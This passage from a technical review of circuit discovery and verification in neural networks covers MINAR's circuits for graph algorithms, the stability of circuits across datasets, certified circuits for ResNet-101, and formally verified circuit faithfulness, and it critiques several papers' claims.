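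The absolute value is taken last, so opposite effects can cancel. For example, a connection with products of 3 at one node and −3 at another scores zero, although it matters at both. He et al. mention that other ways of combining the scores would also work.

A corrupted graph has the same nodes and links as the original, but every length is zero and the starting values are swapped, so that the source starts at 1,000 and the other nodes at 0. Messages still travel between the same nodes, which allows a node-by-node comparison. However, the method never tests how the network responds to a missing or additional link.

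The highest-scoring connections don't necessarily join up, so MINAR takes the highest-scoring one and adds the path from input to output through it that has the largest total score. It then does the same for the next-highest-scoring connection not yet in the circuit. The resulting circuit is always connected and can run by itself.

He and colleagues compared four scores. The first was the formula above. The second averaged the gradient over 20 points between the corrupted and original inputs, much like the integrated gradients in the CoinRun study. The other two were simpler, namely the size of the weight and WeightGrad, the gradient of L with respect to the weight.

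### The ten-connection circuit

Three of the four scores found a circuit with exactly ten connections, the number the theorem predicts. The fourth, WeightGrad, needed twelve. In the ten-connection circuit, each of the two layers uses five connections: two bring the neighbour's state and the link's length into the message function, one completes that function, and two carry the smallest message through the update function.

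He and colleagues tested the circuit on randomly generated graphs of up to 200 nodes, although the training graphs had at most six. For each graph, they summed the relative errors of the nodes within two links of the source, then averaged these sums over all graphs. The average was 0.0578 for the full network, 0.0545 for the circuit alone, and about 21,871 for the network with the circuit removed. The size of the last number means little, because the measure divides the true distance by the network's output. If the true distance is 5 and the output is 0.001, that node alone contributes 4,999. The comparison still shows that the circuit is sufficient and necessary here.

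Four more training runs from different starting weights produced circuits that did the same thing with different neurons. The agreement with a known algorithm is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score alone.

The theorem may also suit the circuit better than the full network. It requires ε to be smaller than η, the penalty for one non-zero parameter, so a single surplus non-zero parameter breaks the condition. A researcher could set everything outside the circuit to zero, including any stray biases, and check whether the remaining ten-parameter network meets the condition. If so, the guarantee would apply to the circuit as a replacement for the full network. He and colleagues rely on test errors instead.

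An earlier version of the experiment left out each node's link to itself, and the network learned another way to keep the old distance. Its circuit had 17 connections, and by reading the weights He and colleagues found that part of it calculates

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

where a is the best distance through a neighbour and b is the node's own. If a is 6 and b is 5, the result is 6 − 1 = 5. If a is 4, the ReLU gives zero and the result is 4.

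The learned weights for a and b are 0.5905 and −0.6102, so the comparison is slightly off. On this reading, the network would keep a neighbour's route up to about 3 per cent longer than the node's own. This hardly matters in the first step from the usual starting values, because a node's own distance is either 0 or 1,000. Still, it shows how reading a circuit can help identify inputs worth testing.

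### A circuit that shrank after the network had learned

After about 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, the full network handled the large test graphs well. The ten connections of the final circuit didn't work by themselves until about epoch 3,000. MINAR found a working circuit at each stage, but the earlier ones were larger, with 73 connections at epoch 1,000 and 31 at epoch 2,000.

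Some other networks first learn rules of thumb that fail on new inputs, then lose those rules later in training. He and colleagues found that the additional connections in their network were instead a necessary part of the working circuit until the penalty on weights produced a more compact one. The version without self-links took about 18,000 epochs to reach the smallest circuit.

A network with good test results can therefore have a large circuit that is hard to read. The clean ten-connection result depended on a small network, a carefully chosen training set and long training with a penalty, and few practical networks meet all three conditions.

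### A shortcut that the test set missed

He and colleagues then trained a single network to output both each node's distance from the source and whether the node was reachable from it within two links. Breadth-first search does the second task by spreading a mark from the source to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, ignoring link lengths. The network received a separate starting mark for this task.

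It classified every node in the test set correctly. MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections out of 18,432 for the two tasks together, almost identical to the Bellman-Ford circuit. Alone, it classified 98.31 per cent of nodes correctly, and removing it reduced accuracy to 81.98 per cent, which is what a network would get by calling every node reachable. The reachability output was

score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × h

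where h is a neuron that represents the shortest distance. The network had not learned a separate search. It called a node reachable if its distance was small enough.

A node counts as reachable if h is below 9.04. If h is 5, the score is about 1.2 and the node counts as reachable. If h is 20, the score is about −3.2 and the node counts as unreachable, even if a single long link joins it to the source. (h is on the neuron's own scale, not in the graph's units of distance.) The formula therefore predicts a failure that did not show up in testing, where accuracy was 100 per cent. Lengthening the links in the test graphs without changing which nodes they connect would be an easy way to test this prediction.

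This is the closest the study comes to diagnosing a failure. He and colleagues exposed the shortcut but did not report testing the network on such graphs or repairing it. A repair would have to add the missing search, because moving the cut-off would only change which distances cause the error.

### Seven algorithms in one network

In the second case study, seven tasks shared one graph network, the processor, which has 99,712 connections and combines messages by taking their maximum. Each task had its own small input and output layers. The training graphs had 4 to 16 nodes, and He and colleagues measured accuracy on new graphs of 16 and 80 nodes.

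| Task | What the network must find | Accuracy, 16 nodes | Accuracy, 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | the previous node when searching level by level | 99.90% | 98.25% |
| Depth-first search | the previous node when following each route to its end | 70.73% | 36.42% |
| Dijkstra | the previous node on the shortest route | 93.37% | 81.50% |
| Prim | links that join all nodes at the lowest total cost | 81.15% | 48.18% |
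| Bellman-Ford | the previous node on the shortest route | 93.75% | 82.55% |
| Articulation points | nodes whose removal splits the graph | 94.63% | 97.42% |
| Bridges | links whose removal splits the graph | 78.68% | 88.22% |

No theorem gives the smallest possible circuit for this processor, so He and colleagues used two measures of fidelity. Positive fidelity measures necessity: it is the share of answers that change when they remove the circuit. Negative fidelity measures sufficiency: it is the share that change when they keep only the circuit. A good circuit has a positive fidelity near 1 and a negative fidelity near 0, the convention also used in *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024). (The formula printed in *MINAR* has the inequality the wrong way round, but the captions follow this convention.)

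The characterisation score is the harmonic mean of positive fidelity and 1 minus negative fidelity. Suppose removing a circuit changes nine answers out of ten, and running it alone changes two. The score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.85. If running it alone changed nine answers, the score would fall to 0.18, so a necessary circuit still scores low if it is insufficient.

The three gradient-based scores beat weight size on most tasks. WeightGrad often did best, although it was the only one that had missed the ten-connection circuit. Recovering a known answer in a small, sparse network is therefore a poor guide to which method will work best in a denser one.

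Positive fidelity can score an incomplete explanation above the correct one. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) tested it on explanations made of parts of the input graph. In one case, the score was highest when the correct explanation was missing half its links. Removing part of a graph can push a network into an unfamiliar state, just as ablation can.

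He and colleagues also measured how much the tasks' circuits overlap. For each pair of circuits, they divided the total absolute weight of the shared connections by the total for connections in either circuit. Each circuit measured contained less than 1 per cent of the processor. The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford, which all use link lengths, overlapped considerably. So did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges, which is consistent with the usual algorithms for the last two relying on depth-first search. The overlap may help to explain why training on related tasks together improves performance, but it also makes repairs riskier, because changing a connection to improve Prim could make Dijkstra worse.

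He and colleagues didn't trace the low accuracies in the table to circuits, though those failures would be natural targets for diagnosis. They searched for circuits on 16-node graphs, not on the 80-node graphs where the network fails most often at depth-first search. Fidelity also mixes right and wrong answers, the problem that Zhang and colleagues found in language-model circuits. The two would be easy to separate here, because a program can supply the right answer for any graph. The results for bridges and articulation points need particular caution. Those tasks depend only on which nodes are linked, but the corrupted graphs kept all the links and removed only a number marking each node's position.

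There is very little other circuit-level work on graph networks. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to GraphCast, a weather-forecasting system built around a graph network, and *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies one to a network that designs molecules. Both look for readable features in a network's internal state rather than for the connections that compute them, so neither shows what a circuit search would find in a graph network used in practice.

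### What a verifier can decide about a graph network

A verifier for an image classifier handles a fixed number of pixels, but a graph can have any number of nodes, which makes some questions impossible to settle by a general method. In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved this for networks that sum their messages, use ReLUs and classify whole graphs. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every such network, whether some graph, of any size, produces a specified output.

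Their proof uses a puzzle about tiles, each with one word on the top and another on the bottom. The task is to lay tiles in a row, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom spell the same string. With the tiles aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, the order 1, 3, 1, 2 gives aabbaaabb on both. Mathematicians have long known that no algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists. Sälzer and Lange showed how to turn any set into a graph network that outputs zero if and only if its input graph encodes a solution. A verifier that could always determine whether such a network ever outputs zero could therefore decide whether any set of tiles has a solution, so no such verifier can exist.

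Verification is possible for networks that classify a single node in a graph of any size, provided that no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours. If the limit is three and the network uses two rounds of messages, which reach only two links away, only trees with at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 nodes need checking. There are finitely many such trees, and the message passing on each can be written as an ordinary ReLU network, which an existing verifier can check. The work grows quickly as the limit rises, and with ten neighbours the largest tree has 101 nodes. Verification becomes impossible again if the specification can require one node to have links to all the others.

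The shortest-path network takes a minimum rather than a sum, so these theorems don't cover it directly. But ReLUs can compute the minimum over a fixed number of neighbours exactly, as they did in the circuit without self-links, so the same approach should work. The impossibility result doesn't conflict with the guarantee of Nerem and colleagues, because it rules out any single method that works for every network, and a proof about a particular network can still exist.

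### Networks whose rules can be proved

Another approach is to restrict the network so that proofs become easy. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues have developed this for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. Graph networks trained on them predict missing facts. A rule is sound for a network if, for every possible set of facts, the network predicts everything the rule derives. An example is

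grantedDegreeTo(x, y) ∧ Person(y) → University(x)

which means that anything that granted a degree to a person is a university. Suppose a network gives x the score ReLU(2n − 1), where n is the number of people to whom x granted a degree, and predicts "university" when the score is at least 1. One graduate is enough, and further facts can only raise n, so the rule is sound. Now suppose the network also subtracts 3 for each company that owns x. A university with one graduate and one corporate owner gets ReLU(2 − 3 − 1) = 0, so the rule is no longer sound.

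The first network is monotonic, meaning that new facts never lower its outputs. A network that combines messages by a maximum or a sum has this property if its weights are non-negative and its other functions never decrease as their inputs rise. A program can check the rule by testing only two small sets of facts, one in which x and y are different and one in which they are the same. Any larger set to which the rule applies contains a copy of one of these, and the additional facts can't undo the prediction.

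*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) shows that, for each network in the class it studies, a set of if-then rules written in the language Datalog can reproduce the network's predictions exactly. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) extends the soundness check to networks that pass their results to a separate function for scoring possible links, as long as that function is monotonic too.

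Graph networks with unrestricted weights did much worse. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) trained a popular type of these networks and proved that no Datalog rule was sound for the trained networks, even though many had high or nearly perfect accuracy. This was true even on test data generated by simple monotonic rules. As with the reachability shortcut, a network could give the right answers without having learned the rule that produced them.

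When Morris and colleagues set weights close to zero to exactly zero during training, the networks gained sound rules but lost accuracy. The effect on accuracy depends on the task. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that restricting networks that average their messages slightly improved performance on data generated by monotonic rules but substantially reduced it on data that included non-monotonic rules. A monotonic network can't learn that a new fact should cancel an earlier conclusion, for example that finding out a bird is a penguin should cancel the conclusion that it can fly.

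Soundness guarantees what the network will predict, but the prediction can still be false. If the rule "anything that employs a person is a university" were proved sound for a network, that network would mislabel every company with an employee as a university, in any knowledge graph.

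## Circuits that stay the same when the examples change

Every circuit search starts from a set of example inputs, and the result depends on which examples are in the set. A researcher can therefore easily find two different circuits for "crocodile" in the same network. There is no known algorithm to check them against, whereas He and colleagues had one for shortest paths.

Suppose a search keeps whichever of two filters has the higher average score over four photographs of crocodiles. A filter for teeth scores 4, 4, 3 and 1, and a filter for water scores 2, 3, 3 and 3. The averages are 3 and 2.75, so the search keeps the teeth filter. Swapping the first photograph for another of a crocodile, on which the teeth filter scores 2 and the water filter scores 4, changes the averages to 2.5 and 3.25. The search then keeps the water filter, although the network is the same and all the photographs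 still show crocodiles.

### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. In GPT-2 Small, they patched every connection exactly, one prompt at a time, and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect was typically about half the average effect. With attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

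They then drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and used each one to search for a circuit. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index (connections shared, divided by connections found in either). The index averaged 0.561 over all models and tasks, which for two circuits of 100 connections each means about 72 shared connections. Circuits from freshly generated datasets averaged 0.790, and circuits from paraphrased prompts averaged 0.799.

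Drawing with replacement leaves out about 37 per cent of the original prompts on average, so the 0.561 comes from a much larger change than swapping a few examples. It may also be lower than the other two figures because the resampled datasets contain fewer distinct prompts.

The circuit also depends on the search settings. On a year-completion task, two versions of the method produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections in one of the Llama models. The circuits shared three connections, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Yet they were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 20 and 19 per cent of prompts.

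Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. They also point out that some instability may come from small samples and rough approximations, which researchers could improve. But a network may also contain several circuits that explain its behaviour equally well, and then researchers couldn't single one out however much data they had.

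### Different circuits with the same function

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Their main task was copying, where the model should continue a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control condition. For each condition, they ran the ACDC search three times in each of five language models, which gave 75 circuits.

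In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for pairs from different bands. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on data from another search in the same band, accuracy stayed within 2 per cent of its original level. Connections found in only one condition couldn't do the task alone. When added to the connections that all conditions shared, they helped 81 to 97 per cent as much on other bands as on their own band. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Comparing only the connections could therefore mislead someone into concluding that the model handles rare and common words differently.

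The tests might have been unable to detect a real difference, so the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule. Circuits for different rules had a Jaccard index of 0.211, and the connections specific to one rule did not help on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

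This is good evidence that the copying circuits are interchangeable on average, but explaining an error requires them to agree on individual inputs. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example was answered correctly in 78 to 93 per cent of cases. In the rest, one circuit succeeded and the other failed, so the explanation of some errors would depend on which circuit was used. Neither study tested an image network.

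Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs find. *Certified Circuits* applies a similar idea to image and language models and adds a proof.

### Voting on random subsets

The proof uses randomised smoothing, a general way to stabilise an unstable procedure. One runs the procedure on many randomly altered copies of its input and takes a vote. Researchers have mostly used it to show that a classifier's label can't change under small changes to an image. Here the input is the whole set of example images, and the random alteration is deletion. For ResNet-101, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the method works as follows:

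1. Take 50 photographs of one class and delete each with probability p_del. At the usual setting of 0.6, about 20 remain.
2. Run an ordinary circuit search on the remaining photographs. The main version scores the 3,840 channels at the ends of the network's four large blocks by a gradient-based measure of relevance, and keeps the top fraction in each block.
3. Repeat this with 1,000 random deletions and count how often the search selects each channel.
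4. Include a channel if its share of the votes is above a threshold τ, exclude it if its share is below 1 − τ, and otherwise abstain. Channels on which the method abstains also stay out of the circuit.

The researchers set τ to 0.95. Since 1,000 runs only estimate a channel's true share of the votes, a statistical test adds a safety margin. It limits the chance of even one wrong decision among the 3,840 channels to 0.1 per cent, which gives the method its 99.9 per cent confidence. Under this test, a channel needs about 982 of the 1,000 votes. The voting adds little computation, because the program scores each photograph once and reuses the scores. Finding a circuit took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for a single ordinary search.

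### How many edits the vote can survive

Suppose someone replaces one of the 50 photographs. In 60 per cent of the runs, the random deletion removes that photograph, so the search uses the same examples as before. The replacement can affect only the other 40 per cent. If more than 95 per cent of the runs originally selected a channel, more than 55 per cent must still select it, whatever the new photograph shows.

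If someone replaces two photographs, both disappear in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the runs. The other 64 per cent could change, so the channel's share could fall to 31 per cent and the majority could reverse. In general, after r edits the share stays above τ − (1 − p_del^r). This is at least one half as long as p_del^r is at least 1.5 − τ, which gives the certified radius, the number of edits that the guarantee covers:

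r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6, the radius is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, which rounds down to 1. An edit adds, removes or replaces one photograph.

A radius of 5 at the same threshold needs a p_del of at least 0.55^(1/5) = 0.887, or about 89 per cent deletion. A typical run would then keep only five or six of the 50 photographs. A deletion rate of 99 per cent gives a radius of 59 but leaves an average of half a photograph, so most runs would have no photographs to search with. Large radii therefore need more examples. With 1,000 photographs per class, the researchers found that circuits with a radius of 59 still scored higher than ordinary ones on all the image sets they tested.

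The proof in *Certified Circuits* shows less than its theorem states. The theorem states that an included channel stays included after up to r edits, and the lay summary says that the selected circuit will not change. The proof shows only that, after up to r edits, most runs will still select any given included channel and reject any given excluded one. A channel whose share of the votes falls from 96 to 56 per cent still has a majority, but the method would now abstain and drop it from the circuit. Even a channel selected in every run could fall to 60 per cent after one edit. A channel with 94 per cent could also rise above the threshold and join the circuit.

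One edit to 50 photographs is also a small change, whereas resampling them as Méloux and colleagues did with prompts would leave out about 18. The evidence for stability beyond the certified radius comes from measurements. When the researchers repeated the whole vote 40 times with different random deletions, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.973, but every repetition used the same photographs. In a harder test, they searched again on unusual images of the same classes. The certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary circuits did, except on ImageNet-O, where both kinds varied a lot.

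### Circuits that score higher than the network

The researchers tested each circuit by setting all other channels in the four blocks to zero and running the network on images of the circuit's class. They used circuits for 100 ImageNet classes, tried a range of sizes, and reported the size with the highest accuracy on each image set. The table gives the average accuracy, with the share of channels kept in brackets.

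| Test images | Full ResNet-101 | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 (0.70) | 0.95 (0.34) |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to be hard | 0.07 | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.34) |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 0.20 | 0.73 (0.40) | 0.93 (0.27) |
| ImageNet-C, blurred photographs | 0.57 | 0.72 (0.70) | 0.92 (0.42) |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the 1,000 classes | 0.81 | 0.93 (0.70) | 0.98 (0.42) |

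The ImageNet row uses the same photographs for the search and the test. The ImageNet-C row uses blurred copies of ImageNet photographs, probably including those used for the search, and the other three rows use new images. From the results on ImageNet-C and the three sets of new images, the researchers conclude that certified circuits capture the concept better and leave out misleading cues.

A simpler explanation is that each circuit biases the network toward its own class, whatever the picture shows. A crocodile circuit that made the network answer "crocodile" for every picture would score 100 per cent on photographs of crocodiles. If each of the 100 classes had a circuit like this, the average would also be 100 per cent, although none of the circuits could distinguish its class from the others. Removing channels could easily create such a bias, because the classes compete for the highest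 score and many of the removed channels support other classes. The researchers themselves suggest that larger circuits score lower because they include competing or spurious features.

The ImageNet-A results make this explanation more likely. To build the set, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) collected photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and discarded every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. For dragonflies, this left 80 of 81,413 photographs. They estimate that people label about 90 per cent of the final set correctly. A third of the channels in a network that scores 7 per cent are unlikely to recognise these objects better than people do. It is more plausible that each circuit favours the one answer that counts as correct.

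The ImageNet-O result is even harder to reconcile with the researchers' reading. Hendrycks and colleagues built this dataset from images of objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, keeping only those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the classes anyway. Every label the network can give is therefore wrong. *Certified Circuits* doesn't explain which label counted as correct for these images, but a score of 0.98 must mean that the circuits gave a wrong label 98 per cent of the time, as one would expect from circuits that favour their own class.

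The size of the improvement also depends on how the search scores channels. When the search used average activation instead of relevance, certification raised accuracy only from 0.80 to 0.82 on ImageNet and from 0.20 to 0.36 on ImageNet-A. A gradient-based score probably selects channels that raise the class's own score, which would make the circuits favour that class more strongly. In a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about 2 percentage points.

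The researchers never ran a class circuit on images of other classes, so nothing in the paper or its appendices rules out this explanation. Certified circuits beat a simple majority vote, but that comparison used the same measure of accuracy. The missing test would be easy to run. If a crocodile circuit labels 95 per cent of crocodiles and 2 per cent of other pictures "crocodile", it has kept what distinguishes crocodiles, but if the second figure is 60 per cent, it has mostly lost the ability to recognise other classes.

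This objection applies less to the experiments on GPT-2 Small, because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. On three tasks, certified circuits matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary circuits with 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections. Voting can therefore remove connections that a task doesn't need. We don't yet know whether voting also makes image circuits better at recognising their class.

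### What a stable circuit can still get wrong

These circuits don't reproduce the network's mistakes, so they can't explain by themselves why it gave the wrong label. On ImageNet-A, the full network is right on 7 per cent of images and the circuits are right on 94 per cent, so the two disagree on at least 87 per cent. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they disagree on at least 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in language models.

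A stable circuit can also contain a misleading cue. For the class "digital watch", the included channels responded to dials and watch faces, while many of the channels the method abstained on responded to hands and wrists. This makes sense if hands appear in only some of the photographs, because the vote then depends on which photographs remain after deletion. But deletion can't expose a cue present in all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. If nearly every example photograph of a hummingbird includes a feeder, a feeder channel could win almost every vote and enter the circuit with a certificate.

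The certificate only concerns how consistently a search selects channels, so it doesn't show that the included channels cause the network's behaviour either. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals for how well causal claims hold up when researchers intervene on a network. *Provable Guarantees for Automated Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* seeks proofs that a circuit agrees with the network over a whole region of inputs.

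The channels left out of a certified circuit may be more useful for diagnosis than those it keeps. If the full network mislabels a photograph that the circuit labels correctly, a researcher could restore the missing channels in groups until the wrong label returns, then repeat this on other photographs with the same error. The circuit would also have to label pictures of other classes correctly. Otherwise, the restored channels may just be the ones that let the network give any other label.

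## Circuits proved faithful over a region of inputs

A circuit can stay the same when its example photographs change and still disagree with its network on most images. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a method for finding circuits whose output is provably close to the network's on every image in a region, whereas earlier methods checked only a sample.

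Testing a circuit on a sample of inputs may not be enough to show that it is faithful over a whole region. Suppose a toy network computes f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), and a circuit keeps only the first term. At x = 1, both give 1, but at x = 1.3, the network gives 1.6 and the circuit gives 1.3. A test at x = 1 alone would miss this error because the dropped term is zero until x exceeds 1.

### Input robustness and patching robustness

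Let R be everything outside the circuit, and let f(z; R ← a) be the output on input z when the values a replace R's own. A circuit is input-robust if

|f(z; R ← a) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

Here δ is the tolerance, and Z contains every image that differs from one of a few example images by at most ε in each pixel. The replacement values a stay fixed, and Hadad and colleagues set them to zero. In the toy network, the largest gap for inputs within 0.3 of x = 1 is 0.3, so the circuit is input-robust for a tolerance of 0.5 but not for 0.2.

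Patching robustness keeps the circuit's input x fixed and varies the replacement values:

|f(x; R ← R(z)) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

R(z) is the set of values R takes when the full network runs on z. The proof covers every set of values that R can take on images in the region, which addresses the complaint that zeros and averages are arbitrary.

The second requirement is weaker than it looks, because those images are all very close to x. At x = 3, the toy network gives 3 + 2 = 5. Setting the second term to zero leaves 3, a gap of 2. Taking the second term from any input between 2.9 and 3.1 gives a value between 1.9 and 2.1, so the gap never exceeds 0.1. The circuit passes, although the part outside it supplies two fifths of the output. Replacing R's values on a cat photograph with its values on a car photograph would remove most of R's information about the cat, but values from such close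 images keep nearly all of it. A proof of patching robustness therefore shows that small fluctuations in the rest of the network have little effect on the output, not that the circuit can work without the rest.

### Joining the network and its circuit

Verifiers usually take one network and one specification, but these definitions compare two computations. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the network and a copy of its circuit into one larger model, which they call a siamese encoding. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image. The joined model outputs both sets of scores, and the verifier tries to prove that they differ by at most δ.

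A verifier should take into account that the network and the circuit receive the same input. Suppose that over a region the network's score for "cat" ranges from 4 to 8 and the circuit's from 3.5 to 7.5. Based on the ranges alone, the two scores could differ by as much as 4.5. But the circuit might always score exactly 0.5 below the network, and a verifier can only prove this if it tracks both scores as functions of the same pixels.

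For patching robustness, the two halves receive different images. The full network runs on z, the circuit runs on x, and extra wiring copies the values of R from the first half to the second. A version with three branches checks both properties at once:

|f(z; R ← R(z′)) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z and every z′ in Z′

### How α,β-CROWN bounds a ReLU network

The verifier in these experiments, α,β-CROWN, has to bound the difference over infinitely many images. Additions and multiplications by constants are easy to bound, so the difficulty lies in the ReLUs. If a ReLU's input x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the verifier doesn't know whether the output is x or zero. It encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

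αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Straight lines are easy to combine across layers, so the verifier can build a linear function of the pixels that bounds the final output. Finding the largest value of that function over the region is simple.

Suppose the network and the circuit contain the same ReLU, and the verifier has to bound ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. If each ReLU had a separate range of 0 to 1, the upper bound would be 1. With the lines, the upper bound is the largest value of (x + 1)/2 − αx, which is 1 for α = 0 and 0.5 for α = 0.5. The program searches for the slopes α that give the tightest bounds, which is why α is in its name.

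If the bound is still too loose, the program splits the region, here into x ≥ 0 and x < 0. In each part both ReLUs are linear, and the bound becomes exactly 0. The β in the name refers to extra variables that add these splits to the calculation. Splitting can eventually settle any such question about a ReLU network, but each split can double the number of cases, so twenty undecided ReLUs can produce about a million cases.

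The bounds get looser with depth, because loose bounds on one layer give the next layer's ReLUs wider input ranges. More of those ReLUs are then undecided, and the lines that bound their outputs lie further apart. If each layer made the bounds 20 per cent too wide and these errors multiplied, the bounds would be about 2.5 times too wide after five layers and about 9,000 times too wide after fifty.

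Hadad and colleagues usually gave the verifier 45 seconds of splitting per query. If time runs out, the verifier returns "unknown", and a search whose result must be proved has to keep the component being tested for removal. The size of a proved circuit therefore depends partly on the strength of the verifier.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

The whole network is trivially faithful to itself, so a proof of faithfulness is only interesting if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four degrees of minimality and illustrate them with six nodes that process two bits, x₁ and x₂. The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 otherwise.

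- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The network combines all six by XOR. Equal values cancel, which leaves x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here only if it gives x₂ for every input.

| Notion | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | there is a component whose removal breaks the circuit | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
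| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The full network is only quasi-minimal, because removing v₁ changes the output but removing v₆ does not. In the second example, v₂ and v₃ cancel each other. Removing one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful by itself. The third example has no such surplus, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ needs both nodes, yet it is still larger than v₁. (Hadad and colleagues illustrate quasi-minimality with the first five nodes, but removing any one of those changes the output, so that circuit is also locally minimal.)

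*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) introduced quasi-minimality. A program can find a quasi-minimal circuit quickly by binary search. It lists the components in some order and removes the first half. If the circuit still works, the program removes more, and if not, it removes fewer. It repeats this until it finds a point where removing one more component breaks the circuit, which takes about seven checks for 72 filters.

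### Greedy search, monotonicity and hitting sets

The main algorithm in the experiments is greedy. It starts with the full network and goes through the components once, removing each one if the circuit stays faithful without it. This takes 72 checks for 72 filters. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but may take up to 2,628 checks.

In the XOR example, greedy search removes v₆, finds that removing any of the other five nodes changes the output, and stops with five nodes when one would be enough. This happens because faithfulness isn't monotonic here. Faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, but in this example v₁ alone is a faithful circuit and adding v₂ makes it unfaithful.

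If faithfulness is monotonic, one greedy pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit that lacked some component c. When the search tried to remove c, the remaining components still included the smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they were faithful. The search would then have removed c, which contradicts c being in the final circuit.

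Hadad and colleagues prove that the combined check of input and patching robustness is monotonic under two conditions. The region for patched values must contain the region for inputs. Also, any values that different parts of the network take on different images must occur together on a single image. The second condition is very restrictive. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

for x between 0 and 1, which the paper uses to show how greedy search can fail when the replacement values are zero. A circuit with only the last term passes the combined check exactly, because the first two terms take their values from the same input z′ and cancel. Adding the first term to the circuit gives x − z′ + x, which can be wrong by as much as 1. So adding a component breaks the circuit, and faithfulness isn't monotonic. The theorem's condition fails because the first two terms are always equal, and no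 single input can make them differ.

The same problem affects any network with several layers. The first layer's outputs determine the second's, so first-layer values from one image don't normally occur with second-layer values from another. They could occur together for every pair of images only if the second layer's output were constant throughout the region. The theorem therefore doesn't seem to cover the trained networks in the experiments, and Hadad and colleagues don't report testing monotonicity directly.

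When faithfulness is monotonic, we can also find the smallest faithful circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. A hitting set contains at least one member of every blocking set. Every faithful circuit must be a hitting set, and the smallest hitting set is a cardinally minimal circuit.

Suppose a network has filters a, b, c and d, and a circuit is faithful if it contains a and at least one of b and c. Testing single filters finds the blocking set {a}. The smallest hitting set is then {a}, which isn't faithful, so the smallest faithful circuit needs at least one filter and probably more. Testing pairs adds the blocking set {b, c}. No single filter hits both sets, but {a, b} does, so once the verifier confirms that {a, b} is faithful, it is a smallest faithful circuit.

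For the MNIST network described below, Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three neurons on 50 images, which took thousands of queries per image. The greedy circuits were never smaller than the hitting sets, and some were the same size. One run, which they excluded from the results, returned an empty circuit because the score stayed within the tolerance even when every neuron was patched from a nearly identical image. This is expected, since patching robustness is a weak condition.

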